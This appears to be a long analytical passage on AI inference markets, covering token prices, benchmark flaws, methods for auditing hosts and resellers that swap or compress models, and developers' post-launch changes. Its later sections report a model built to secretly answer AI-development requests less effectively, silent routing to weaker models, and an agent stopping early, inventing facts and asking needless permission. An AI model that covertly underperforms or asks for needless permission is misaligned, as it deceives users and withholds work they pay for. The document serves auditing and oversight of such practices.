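The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last, because a developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its users but has to pay to run it each time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his analysis but argues that the cost of reaching any given capability falls rapidly, so a task that is expensive today soon becomes cheap.

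The two sides partly measure different things. When the task stays the same, its cost falls. The WeirdML results show this for coding, and because they measure dollars per task, they include the cost of the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, and also found an exponential decline. Average bills can still rise because customers give models longer and harder jobs. Bills that rise for this reason are evidence against unraveling, since buyers who doubted the models' quality would be unlikely to give them more work.

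If sellers padded answers to bill for more tokens, the cost per task at fixed accuracy would also rise, but the increase would not appear in token prices.

### Total use and spending

Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the venture firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on generative AI through APIs rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. OpenRouter alone handled more than 100 trillion tokens that year. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, in *AI Premium*, analyzed 380 trillion tokens from the platform, which they put at about 2 percent of current monthly use worldwide.

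By the middle of 2026 some customers were trying to limit their spending on AI. The Economist's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs* reported in June that the fashion for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, was ending. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes businesses using OpenRouter to compare prices and move simpler tasks to cheaper models. Neither gives a figure for total use, so it is unclear whether growth has slowed or companies have just become more careful.

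Economizing on simple tasks is a sensible response to a large bill, whereas in an unraveling market buyers would retreat from the uses in which they cannot check quality. Demirer and colleagues' data by type of use come close to testing this. Programming made up nearly half of recent tokens on OpenRouter and had the highest average model score, 0.51. Translation had the lowest, 0.32, and its users paid $0.17 per million tokens sent, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization.

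Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but people who can't read the target language can't easily judge a translation. If buyers refused to pay for quality they couldn't verify, this gap would result. Demirer and colleagues instead attribute it to need, because translation is easier for a model than programming. Science fits their explanation better, since scientific answers are often hard to check, yet science had the second-highest average score, 0.47. The data don't measure how good the translations were, so they can't rule out a lemons problem in translation.

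### Do customers still pay more for better models?

Comparing closed and open-weight models tests whether the premium for better products is shrinking, because customers can buy both on the same platform at very different prices.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open-weight model costs about 90 percent less than a closed one with the same score. Open-weight models still account for a minority of use. The study's introduction gives their share of tokens as consistently below 30 percent, but a later section shows it rising from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent by December. The August peak is hard to reconcile with another study of the same platform.

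That study, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), covers May to September 2025 and finds an open-weight share of 15 to 30 percent. Closed models took about 80 percent of tokens and 96 percent of revenue, although they cost six times as much on average as open-weight models. Their advantage on tests was modest. Weighted by use, open-weight models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The time an open-weight model needed to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI, using a broader index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

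Some customers appear to pay more for models that score lower on tests. Nagle and Yue compare Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Qwen scored 75 percent on GPQA against GPT-4.1's 67, and 52 percent on a coding test against 46. It cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given test, then calculated the bill if all use had moved to it. The bill would have been 57 to 80 percent lower, depending on the test and on how they chose among several suitable replacements. Extrapolated to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, the median saving was $24.8 billion. This extrapolation assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical, which they call a very strong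 assumption.

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why customers forgo such large savings, but cannot separate them empirically. Tests may miss qualities that matter in daily work, such as reliability, style or safety. Moving to another model takes effort once a company has tuned its instructions to the old one. An established seller can be held to account if something goes wrong. Some buyers may not know about cheaper alternatives, or may wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors.

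Ignorance of new models is unlikely to be the main reason. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose, according to Demirer and colleagues. In their Azure data, nearly half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, up from about a quarter two years earlier. Most of those firms still gave more than 90 percent of their use to a single model, which suggests that they try out alternatives, and so learn at least something about them, before settling on one.

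Closed models have kept their price premium over open-weight models. Nagle and Yue found the price gap between the two roughly constant during the months they studied, after the gap in test scores had narrowed. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price for life, and that their successors enter at about the same price. Sellers changed the price of closed models in only 0.9 percent of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. If buyers were treating all models as average, as in a market for lemons, sellers of the better-known ones could not have held their prices while rivals' prices fell.

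A lasting premium means that developers with a reputation for good models can charge more because of it, which Cameron thought impossible. It does not prove that the more expensive product is better, since customers may be paying for a familiar name. Token revenue does not show whether developers recover the cost of training, so the role of investors' money remains unclear.

The lower price of open-weight models could be due to a separate lemons problem among the companies that host them. A customer who suspects that some hosts cut corners would offer less to all of them. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for the same open-weight model varied widely between hosts, and that speed was the only measured difference in service with a statistically significant link to price.

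Cameron's forecast has so far failed for customers who build software on models. But he was thinking of users without expertise, whom the data barely cover. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers at young companies, and both studies leave out people who pay a monthly fee for a chat service. Those subscribers benefit indirectly because model developers also have to satisfy expert customers, but only if subscribers get the same quality as the experts.

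### Could faulty tests reverse the result?

All of these findings rely on tests, and some of the tests have turned out to be bad. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers, including OpenAI, had long used to advertise their models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and concluded that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score only about 84 percent. OpenAI also concluded that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Epoch AI has since rated the test "Flawed".

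Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that the site had let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and picks the highest-scoring one, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so this selection could change the order of close rivals but would not make a poor model look excellent. Developers that tune a model to the voters' tastes could gain more.

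Errors of this size would not overturn the finding that prices fell. At almost any given score, prices on OpenRouter differ by up to a factor of 100. Even in the harshest case, where every model at GPT-4's level except the most expensive has an inflated score, prices would still have fallen about tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

The finding that customers receive better quality would be somewhat easier to overturn. The median score rose 14 points on a 100-point scale in 2025. If training on leaked questions raised newer models' scores by 30 points on one of the eight tests in the index, a simple average would rise by less than 4 points. Four of the eight tests would need to be inflated that much, for newer models only, to account for the whole rise. Epoch's index draws on more than three dozen tests, but Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* notes that a model needs only four scores to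 get a rating, so one inflated score matters more for some models than for others.

The larger risk is that developers train their models for tests in general, which would inflate many scores at once. Demirer and colleagues argue that the choice of test hardly matters because scores on different tests rise and fall together, but widespread training for tests would also make scores move together. Customers' behavior is therefore better evidence than any score. Programmers kept choosing newer models for work in which failure is easy to see, and they paid with their own money.

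Comparisons between close rivals are much less reliable. Qwen led GPT-4.1 by 8 points on one test and 6 on the other, and a modest amount of leaked test material could account for that lead. The customers who stayed with GPT-4.1 may have known something that the scores did not reflect. The estimate of $24.8 billion in missed savings depends on many such comparisons, so correcting for faulty tests could shrink it greatly. The thousandfold price fall would also shrink, but it would not disappear.

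Demirer and colleagues could match only 49 percent of the models on OpenRouter to a test result, although these accounted for 87 percent of tokens. Poor products could be common among the remaining, little-used models without affecting the averages.

Even for the models with scores, the data treat each model as the same product wherever a customer buys it. Demirer and colleagues give each model one score regardless of host, though they note that hosts can reduce the amount of text a model accepts or run it at lower numerical precision. According to the notes to its *AIKoD data*, the OECD averages quality across all offers of the same model. A host that sold a compressed copy under the original name would lower the price in both series but barely change the recorded quality.

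## Testing hosts and resellers: whether buyers get the model they pay for

A host can profit by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Suppose it charges $4.50 per million tokens for a model that costs $4 to run, and a smaller model costs $0.50 to run. If the host answers 20 percent of requests with the smaller model, its average cost falls to $3.30 (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.50) and its profit rises from $0.50 to $1.20. It could then cut its price to $3.80 and still earn $0.50, while an honest rival that matched the price would lose $0.20.

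This kind of model substitution is not always deliberate cheating. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may send requests to a less busy variant when the advertised model is overloaded. Customers still don't get the model they chose, and they usually see only the output text, which doesn't show which model produced it.

### Quantization, and why honest hosts differ

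A host can also compress the advertised model through quantization, which means storing its weights at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so the compressed copy needs fewer chips and often answers faster. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each next word. The model usually keeps most of its ability, though some users have reported that compressed Llama 3 models do worse on long pieces of writing.

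Many hosts disclose the precision at which they run a model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 37 endpoints on OpenRouter, each of which is one host's access point for one model. The endpoints served two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Four endpoints were listed at 16-bit precision, 15 at 8-bit and eight at 4-bit. The other ten had no listed precision.

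Honest hosts also differ in other ways, most of them undocumented. They run different software and make different choices about how much randomness to allow in word choice, whether to discourage repetition, and which standing instructions to add before the customer's text. Even the developer of the Qwen model penalizes words that have already appeared, so its own service does not answer exactly as the published weights would without that penalty. Different answers from two hosts are therefore weak evidence that one of them is cheating.

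### An audit step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the test that most later work builds on. It compares many answers from a host with many from a trusted copy of the model, because answers from the same model vary by chance.

1. The auditor runs the published weights and collects reference answers. Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens, and collected about ten answers per extract.
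2. The auditor sends the same requests to the host, with the same settings.
3. The auditor calculates a test statistic, a number that measures how far apart the two sets are. For each pair of answers to the same request, this test counts the positions where both have the same token. It adds the average count within the reference set to the average within the host's set, and subtracts twice the average between the sets. If all three averages are 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sets match in only 10 positions, it is 4.
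4. The auditor works out how large a distance chance alone would produce, by repeating the comparison 1,000 times with both sets drawn from the reference model. A host fails if its distance is larger than 95 percent of these. The false-alarm rate, the share of honest hosts that fail, is then 5 percent.

In trials with compressed and watermarked models, the test's power (the share of altered models it catches) had a median of 77.4 percent. A harder version, which compares characters instead of tokens, caught every swap between unrelated models but only about three quarters of swaps between certain Llama models.

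If an auditor tests 20 honest hosts with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, one will fail on average, and the chance that at least one fails is 64 percent. Lowering the rate to 0.25 percent per host cuts that chance to about 5 percent, but the test then misses more real substitutions. Retesting every failed host with fresh requests is often better.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies offering four Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights published by Meta, the models' developer. If all 31 endpoints had run those weights with the reference settings, a test at the 5 percent significance level would have flagged only one or two by chance, so most of the 11 differences are probably real. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's answers would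 have. But the test cannot identify the cause, which might be compression, a hidden watermark, extra training or a setting that the host got wrong.

### What other tests can and cannot detect

Simpler checks work poorly on compressed models. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the output of four open-weight models from that of their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The same method separated unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking a model what it is usually yields its family name, but rarely its correct size or precision. Gao and colleagues' test also did worse here than in its original trials, catching fewer than one in five compressed copies of the smaller models.

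*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of paid requests to one per question. The auditor runs their own copy of the model on each question many times, say 100. They score every answer, including the host's, by how unusual its words are according to that model's predictions, and note where the host's answer ranks. Across many questions, the host's answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking if it runs the same model, and bunch together if it runs a different one. A statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures the bunching. With the same number of paid requests, this method caught more altered models than Gao and colleagues' test in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried. It works only for models with public weights and assumes that the auditor knows the host's settings.

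That assumption matters in practice. Mei and colleagues adapted both earlier tests to tolerate the range of settings honest hosts use. With 200 requests and short answers, neither adapted test caught a host that used a different model for 10 percent of requests. The comparison comes from a company promoting its own method, but the difficulty is real, because 180 of the 200 answers come from the right model and the other 20 barely move the average.

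Their own method scores each answer by how surprising it is under the advertised model, adjusts for the host's overall level of randomness, and counts the outliers. A host fails if more than five to eight answers in 200 are outliers, with the exact limit depending on the model and the length of the answers. The table gives the share of partial substitutions that the method caught with 200 requests when the substitute was the previous Qwen release or a cheaper Gemma model.

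| Share of requests swapped | Qwen, short answers | Qwen, long answers | Gemma, short answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 19% | 29% | 95% |
| 10% | 33% | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| 25% | 73% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Substitutes from unrelated families were much easier to catch than the previous release of the same model. When the older Qwen came from its developer's platform and gave long answers, the method caught it at most 7 percent of the time. Some openly disclosed practices also look like substitution. One host documents that it adds its own instructions to every request, and it failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

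Mei and colleagues treated 26 of the endpoints as honest, based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check. None of the 26 failed more than 6.9 percent of repeated audits. The researchers present this as proof that the method rarely flags honest hosts. It is also evidence that none of the 26 sent as much as a quarter of its requests to an unrelated model, because an endpoint that did so would have failed nearly every audit.

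Methods that need only a model's text output can also test closed models, as long as the auditor has a trusted source for comparison. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask an endpoint for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at being random, and each deviates in its own way. Their method, IRIS, learns these patterns from 17 commercial and open models, then estimates which models are answering and how often. When 30 percent of 80 requests were swapped to another model, IRIS detected the swapping in 85 percent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent, and estimated the share swapped to within about 4 percentage points. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that IRIS could tell apart well enough. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models. Zhang and colleagues built the mixed traffic themselves from real answers,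 so the trial does not show how often hosts swap models.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use similar habits but ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Asking five questions 50 times each was enough to tell the advertised model from a full substitute in nearly all of 240 pairings. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. They tested partial substitution only in simulations. A host serving the right model can also fail the audit if a setting has changed.

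| Test | What the auditor needs | What it detects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trusted copy, several answers per request | Most swaps, some compression | Cannot separate a cheap substitute from odd settings |
| Zhu and colleagues | Published weights | Compression, extra training, full swaps | Needs the host's settings |
| Mei and colleagues | Published weights | Swaps of 10 percent or more, in most cases | Previous releases; 4-bit copies when answers are short |
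| IRIS | Text from a trusted source | Partial swaps, and their share | Close relatives |
| Miao and colleagues | Text from a trusted source | Full swaps | Cannot tell a swap from changed settings |

When IRIS compared hosts of the same open-weight model, it could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to compression and the hosts' software. This result and the 26 endpoints that passed suggest that customers of ordinary hosts get slightly different versions of the advertised model, and seldom a different model altogether.

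### Unofficial resellers

Evidence of false labels is much stronger for "shadow APIs", the unofficial resellers studied in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They sell access with their own credentials and don't document where requests go. OpenRouter is not one of them, because it discloses its routing. The researchers began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects with public code that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 called a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses and arrived at the study's 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where model developers restrict access. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

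Between September and December 2025 the researchers audited three services, labeled A, E and H, which they chose for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models on each service, 24 endpoints in all, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs.

The widest gap was on medical exam questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the three resellers. On legal questions it lost 40 to 43 points. Other models lost much less, and the average loss across three models and both subjects was 15 to 17 points at each reseller. On mathematics and science tests, the average loss was 2.6 points at reseller E, 6.5 at H and 9.8 at A, although two models lost about 40 points in competition mathematics at A. On safety tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared less willing to give harmful answers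 through the resellers than through Google, so a researcher who relied on the resellers would have understated the risk.

The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a program that sends fixed questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely. In a trial on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap was right 96 percent of the time and raised false alarms in 3 percent of cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would yield about one mismatch.

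Gemini 2.5 Flash passed identification at all three services, including where it failed the medical questions. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. A buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the worst loss of quality in the study.

Not every mismatch was a downgrade. Four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which probably wouldn't save a reseller money. Other cases look more like cheating. H's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-5 at A and E matched GLM-4-9B, another small model, but these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics, where a model that small should have done far worse. The researchers suggest that a substitute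 can keep up on standard tests, but LLMmap may have misidentified these endpoints, or the services may have sent different requests to different models.

The study describes three pricing patterns:

- Charging a premium. A charged more than seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its answers matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Charging the official price for a cheap substitute. A did this with GPT-5, which matched GLM-4-9B.
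- Adding a small markup. H charged 9 percent more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, which matched Qwen2.5-7B.

None of these three examples offered a discount. Their customers paid for access they could not easily get elsewhere. Across all 24 endpoints, a higher price did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, and the researchers conclude that price is no guide to quality. That conclusion goes a little too far, because 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate link.

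The researchers apply their findings on quality and identity only to the 24 endpoints, not to the other 14 services, and they say sellers can change suppliers without notice. A match with another model supports the claim of substitution but does not prove it, and an endpoint that passes every test may still be running a close imitation. The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the label and the evidence, without asserting that the seller intended it.

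### Fraud or unraveling

*Real Money, Fake Models* compares this market to a market for lemons because sellers know where they send requests, while buyers see only a name and a price. The comparison fits in that respect, but unraveling also requires better sellers to leave. Four of the 17 services had closed by the end of the study, and the researchers do not report whether those four were better or worse than the rest. If they were the worst, their closing would have improved the market.

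Buyers do not seem to have found the better sellers either. Three of E's eight endpoints passed all four of the study's checks (identity, similarity of answers, accuracy and stability), and none of A's did. Yet A ranked first of the 17 services by GitHub stars on the projects that used them. Stars measure interest in a project rather than sales of the service it uses, so this is only weak evidence that bad service does little harm to a reseller's business.

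Many customers of shadow APIs cannot buy from official channels because the developers do not sell where they live. Law and company policy keep the official sellers out of those places, not prices too low to support good service. Customers elsewhere could switch to official channels, but none of these audits followed customers over time to see whether they did. Closed models have mostly kept their launch prices on OpenRouter, so there is no sign yet that fakes have forced the official sellers to charge less. On present evidence, the shadow market looks like fraud by some sellers in a market that honest sellers mostly never entered.

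Ordinary hosts of open-weight models are more exposed to unraveling because careful and careless hosts compete for the same customers under the same model name. The number of hosts on OpenRouter more than tripled in 2025, which does not suggest that hosts are leaving the market overall. But only four of the 37 endpoints in Mei and colleagues' sample advertised 16-bit precision. Hosts that offered it may have lost customers to cheaper rivals, or customers may have found 8-bit copies good enough, and we can't tell which from a single survey. The ten endpoints that gave no precision are hard to reconcile with Grossman's theory of disclosure. He expects buyers to assume the worst of sellers who disclose nothing, which would give those hosts a strong reason to state their precision unless it was 4-bit.

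Cheap audits could keep this part of the market from unraveling. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, a reseller could test one model at 90 hosts every day for less than $5. About four or five honest hosts would fail each day by chance, and a second test would clear nearly all of them. A host that adds its own instructions would fail the second test too, so the reseller would have to ask hosts about their settings before dropping any of them.

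Some unofficial resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, and independent websites offer to check endpoints for substitution. A badge that a seller awards itself is worth little, because the buyer cannot verify it. Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware, chips that can certify which program they are running, so that customers could confirm the model without statistical tests. Hosts would have to install the hardware and accept some loss of speed. Those that run the full model would gain the most, and once enough of them had installed the hardware, customers could treat a host's refusal as a warning.

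## Testing developers: whether models get worse after purchase

Auditors can catch a dishonest host because they have a trusted copy of the model to compare it with. When a developer changes its own closed model, nobody outside the company has such a copy, so customers can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier. Users have complained for years that developers quietly weaken, or "nerf", models after launch. Developers plausibly have a motive to do so, at least where subscribers pay a flat fee.

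### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code. But it got better at questions that require combining several facts, and GPT-3.5 got much better at identifying primes.

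A model's behavior can change without its ability falling. If a newer version wraps its code in extra formatting marks, a test that runs the output directly records a failure, though the code itself may be correct. A model that declines to answer an opinion survey may still be able to answer it. If a model is guessing on yes-or-no questions, its accuracy can swing widely when it starts to favor the other answer. To show that ability has fallen, a tester would have to try several ways of asking and find that none of them restores the old result. Either a change in behavior or a loss of ability could break software that customers had built on the March version.

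Some of the difference between two tests is always noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, notes that Chen and colleagues also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. A fall of 33 points is far outside that range, but a fall of 3 points might be noise. The paper also cites a newer study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations and repeated the test two months later. The mix of harmful and helpful behavior had flipped by the second test, although the model's name in the API was the same. A developer can update the model behind such a name without telling anyone, and neither study can show why a developer did so.

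### Three faults in 2025

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three faults in the systems that run the models.

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault hit 0.8 percent of requests at first. After a change on August 29 in how the company spread its traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.
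- From August 25, a bad setting on one type of chip made models drop Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in code.
- A change to the way Claude picks its next word exposed an older software fault, which sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration.

The company says its own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

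Anthropic added that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot check this claim, and a developer that did cut quality would probably say the same. The technical account deserves more weight, because it contains details that embarrass the company and some that outsiders could have tested. For example, the second fault did not affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, so an auditor who had sent the same requests through Amazon, Google and Anthropic in late August might have seen the difference. Thai text also appeared in English answers, which is unlikely to result from an attempt to save on computing.

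### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next round of complaints was about Claude Code itself, an agent that reads, edits and runs a programmer's files. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model and says that customers who called the models directly through the API were not affected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
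|---|---|
| Early February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, which decides for itself how much to reason about each task. Claude Code runs it at high effort |
| March 4 | Anthropic lowers the default effort to medium |
| March 26 | Anthropic releases a change to stored conversations that contains a fault |
| April 2 | An outside engineer publishes an analysis of thousands of her team's sessions |
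| April 7 | Anthropic reverses the effort change |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the fault |
| April 16 | Anthropic adds an instruction to write less, and releases Opus 4.7 |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes the instruction |
| April 23 | Anthropic resets all subscribers' usage limits |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Claude Code users saw a pop-up explaining the change and could switch back, but most stayed on medium. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that people using Claude's desktop program on the Pro plan could not change the default.

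The March 26 change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a fault made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Some users also hit their usage limits sooner than expected, so they got less use for the same fee. Anthropic believes this happened because the deletions stopped its servers from reusing text they had already processed.

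On April 16 Anthropic told Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, and on one of them Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did 3 percent worse. Hardly any customer could have measured a loss of that size. A customer would need about 2,900 tasks from before the change, and as many from the four days the instruction was in place, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80 to 77 percent with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

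### What outsiders measured

The outside engineer was Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. She analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model opens a file or runs a command. According to Claw Times, which relays a report by The Register, the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Her team also used a program to catch Claude stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission. It found no cases before March 8, then about ten a day through the end of the month.

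Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent, which makes a comparison over time more credible. But her data came from one team with no control group, and its projects may have become harder. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning, and she had taken this to mean the model was reasoning less.

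Anthropic's post-mortem does not explain everything she found. According to Nolan's account of the analysis, the shift toward editing without reading began in late February, before any of the three changes. One possible cause is the feature that lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason. On the forum Hacker News, Cherny, writing as bcherny, told a user who had sent in five faulty sessions that all of them had run at high effort, but that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suggested turning the feature off while the company investigated. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another still got poor results. The later post-mortem does not list this feature among the causes.

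A widely shared benchmark result was much weaker evidence of decline than it first appeared. BridgeBench's creators announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on their coding test had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft called this "incredibly bad science", BeInCrypto reported. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, and results on the six shared tasks had barely changed. If Claude still scored about 83 percent on those six, it must have scored about 65 percent on the 24 new ones, so the new tasks were harder.

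Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Nolan noted that it had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours, and that a senior OpenAI executive had also claimed there was a shortage in an internal memo, though a rival has its own reasons to say so. According to Techzine, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team denied that the company weakens models to handle peak loads. Cherny said users had complained that high effort used too many tokens. Lower effort saves computing power whatever the reason for it, so the motive is unclear from the public record.

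The post-mortem also says, "We never intentionally degrade our models." That may be true of the models' weights, but Anthropic intentionally lowered the default effort, and by its own account it knew that answers would get slightly worse. Subscribers pay for the answers, so most would assume the denial covers changes like this one.

### When the developer itself substitutes a model

Developers, like resellers, sometimes swap one model for another. In September 2025, after strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't ask would not have known about the switch.

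OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity, and that legitimate security work could trigger the monitors. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool told users about the switch. On February 12, 2026, a paying customer noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered, according to the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Few customers read logs, but this one identified the model correctly, unlike the labels of some unofficial resellers.

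Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on a policy that Anthropic had described in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety document published with it. When Fable 5 detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, it would answer less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. An auditor who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have had to recognize that the answer was deliberately weak.

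After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologized within about a day and promised to make the limits visible, with a notice whenever an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the limits because people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so those take longer to build than hidden ones, which can also be narrower. Critics saw a commercial interest as well, because the customers affected included possible competitors, while Anthropic kept full use of the model for its own research.

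Even visible substitution makes outside testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to learn which answers came from Fable 5.

### Reasoning tokens and the bill

A customer who cannot see a model's reasoning cannot tell how long it was. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and writes a 500-token answer after 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning. The bill is 5 cents, of which 4.5 cents is for text the customer never sees. A seller who overstated the reasoning as 5,500 tokens would collect another cent, or 20 percent more.

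Claude Code subscribers pay a flat fee with usage limits, so the worry for them is too little reasoning, not too much. Anthropic made this harder to check in early 2026 by hiding the full reasoning from users just as the dispute began.

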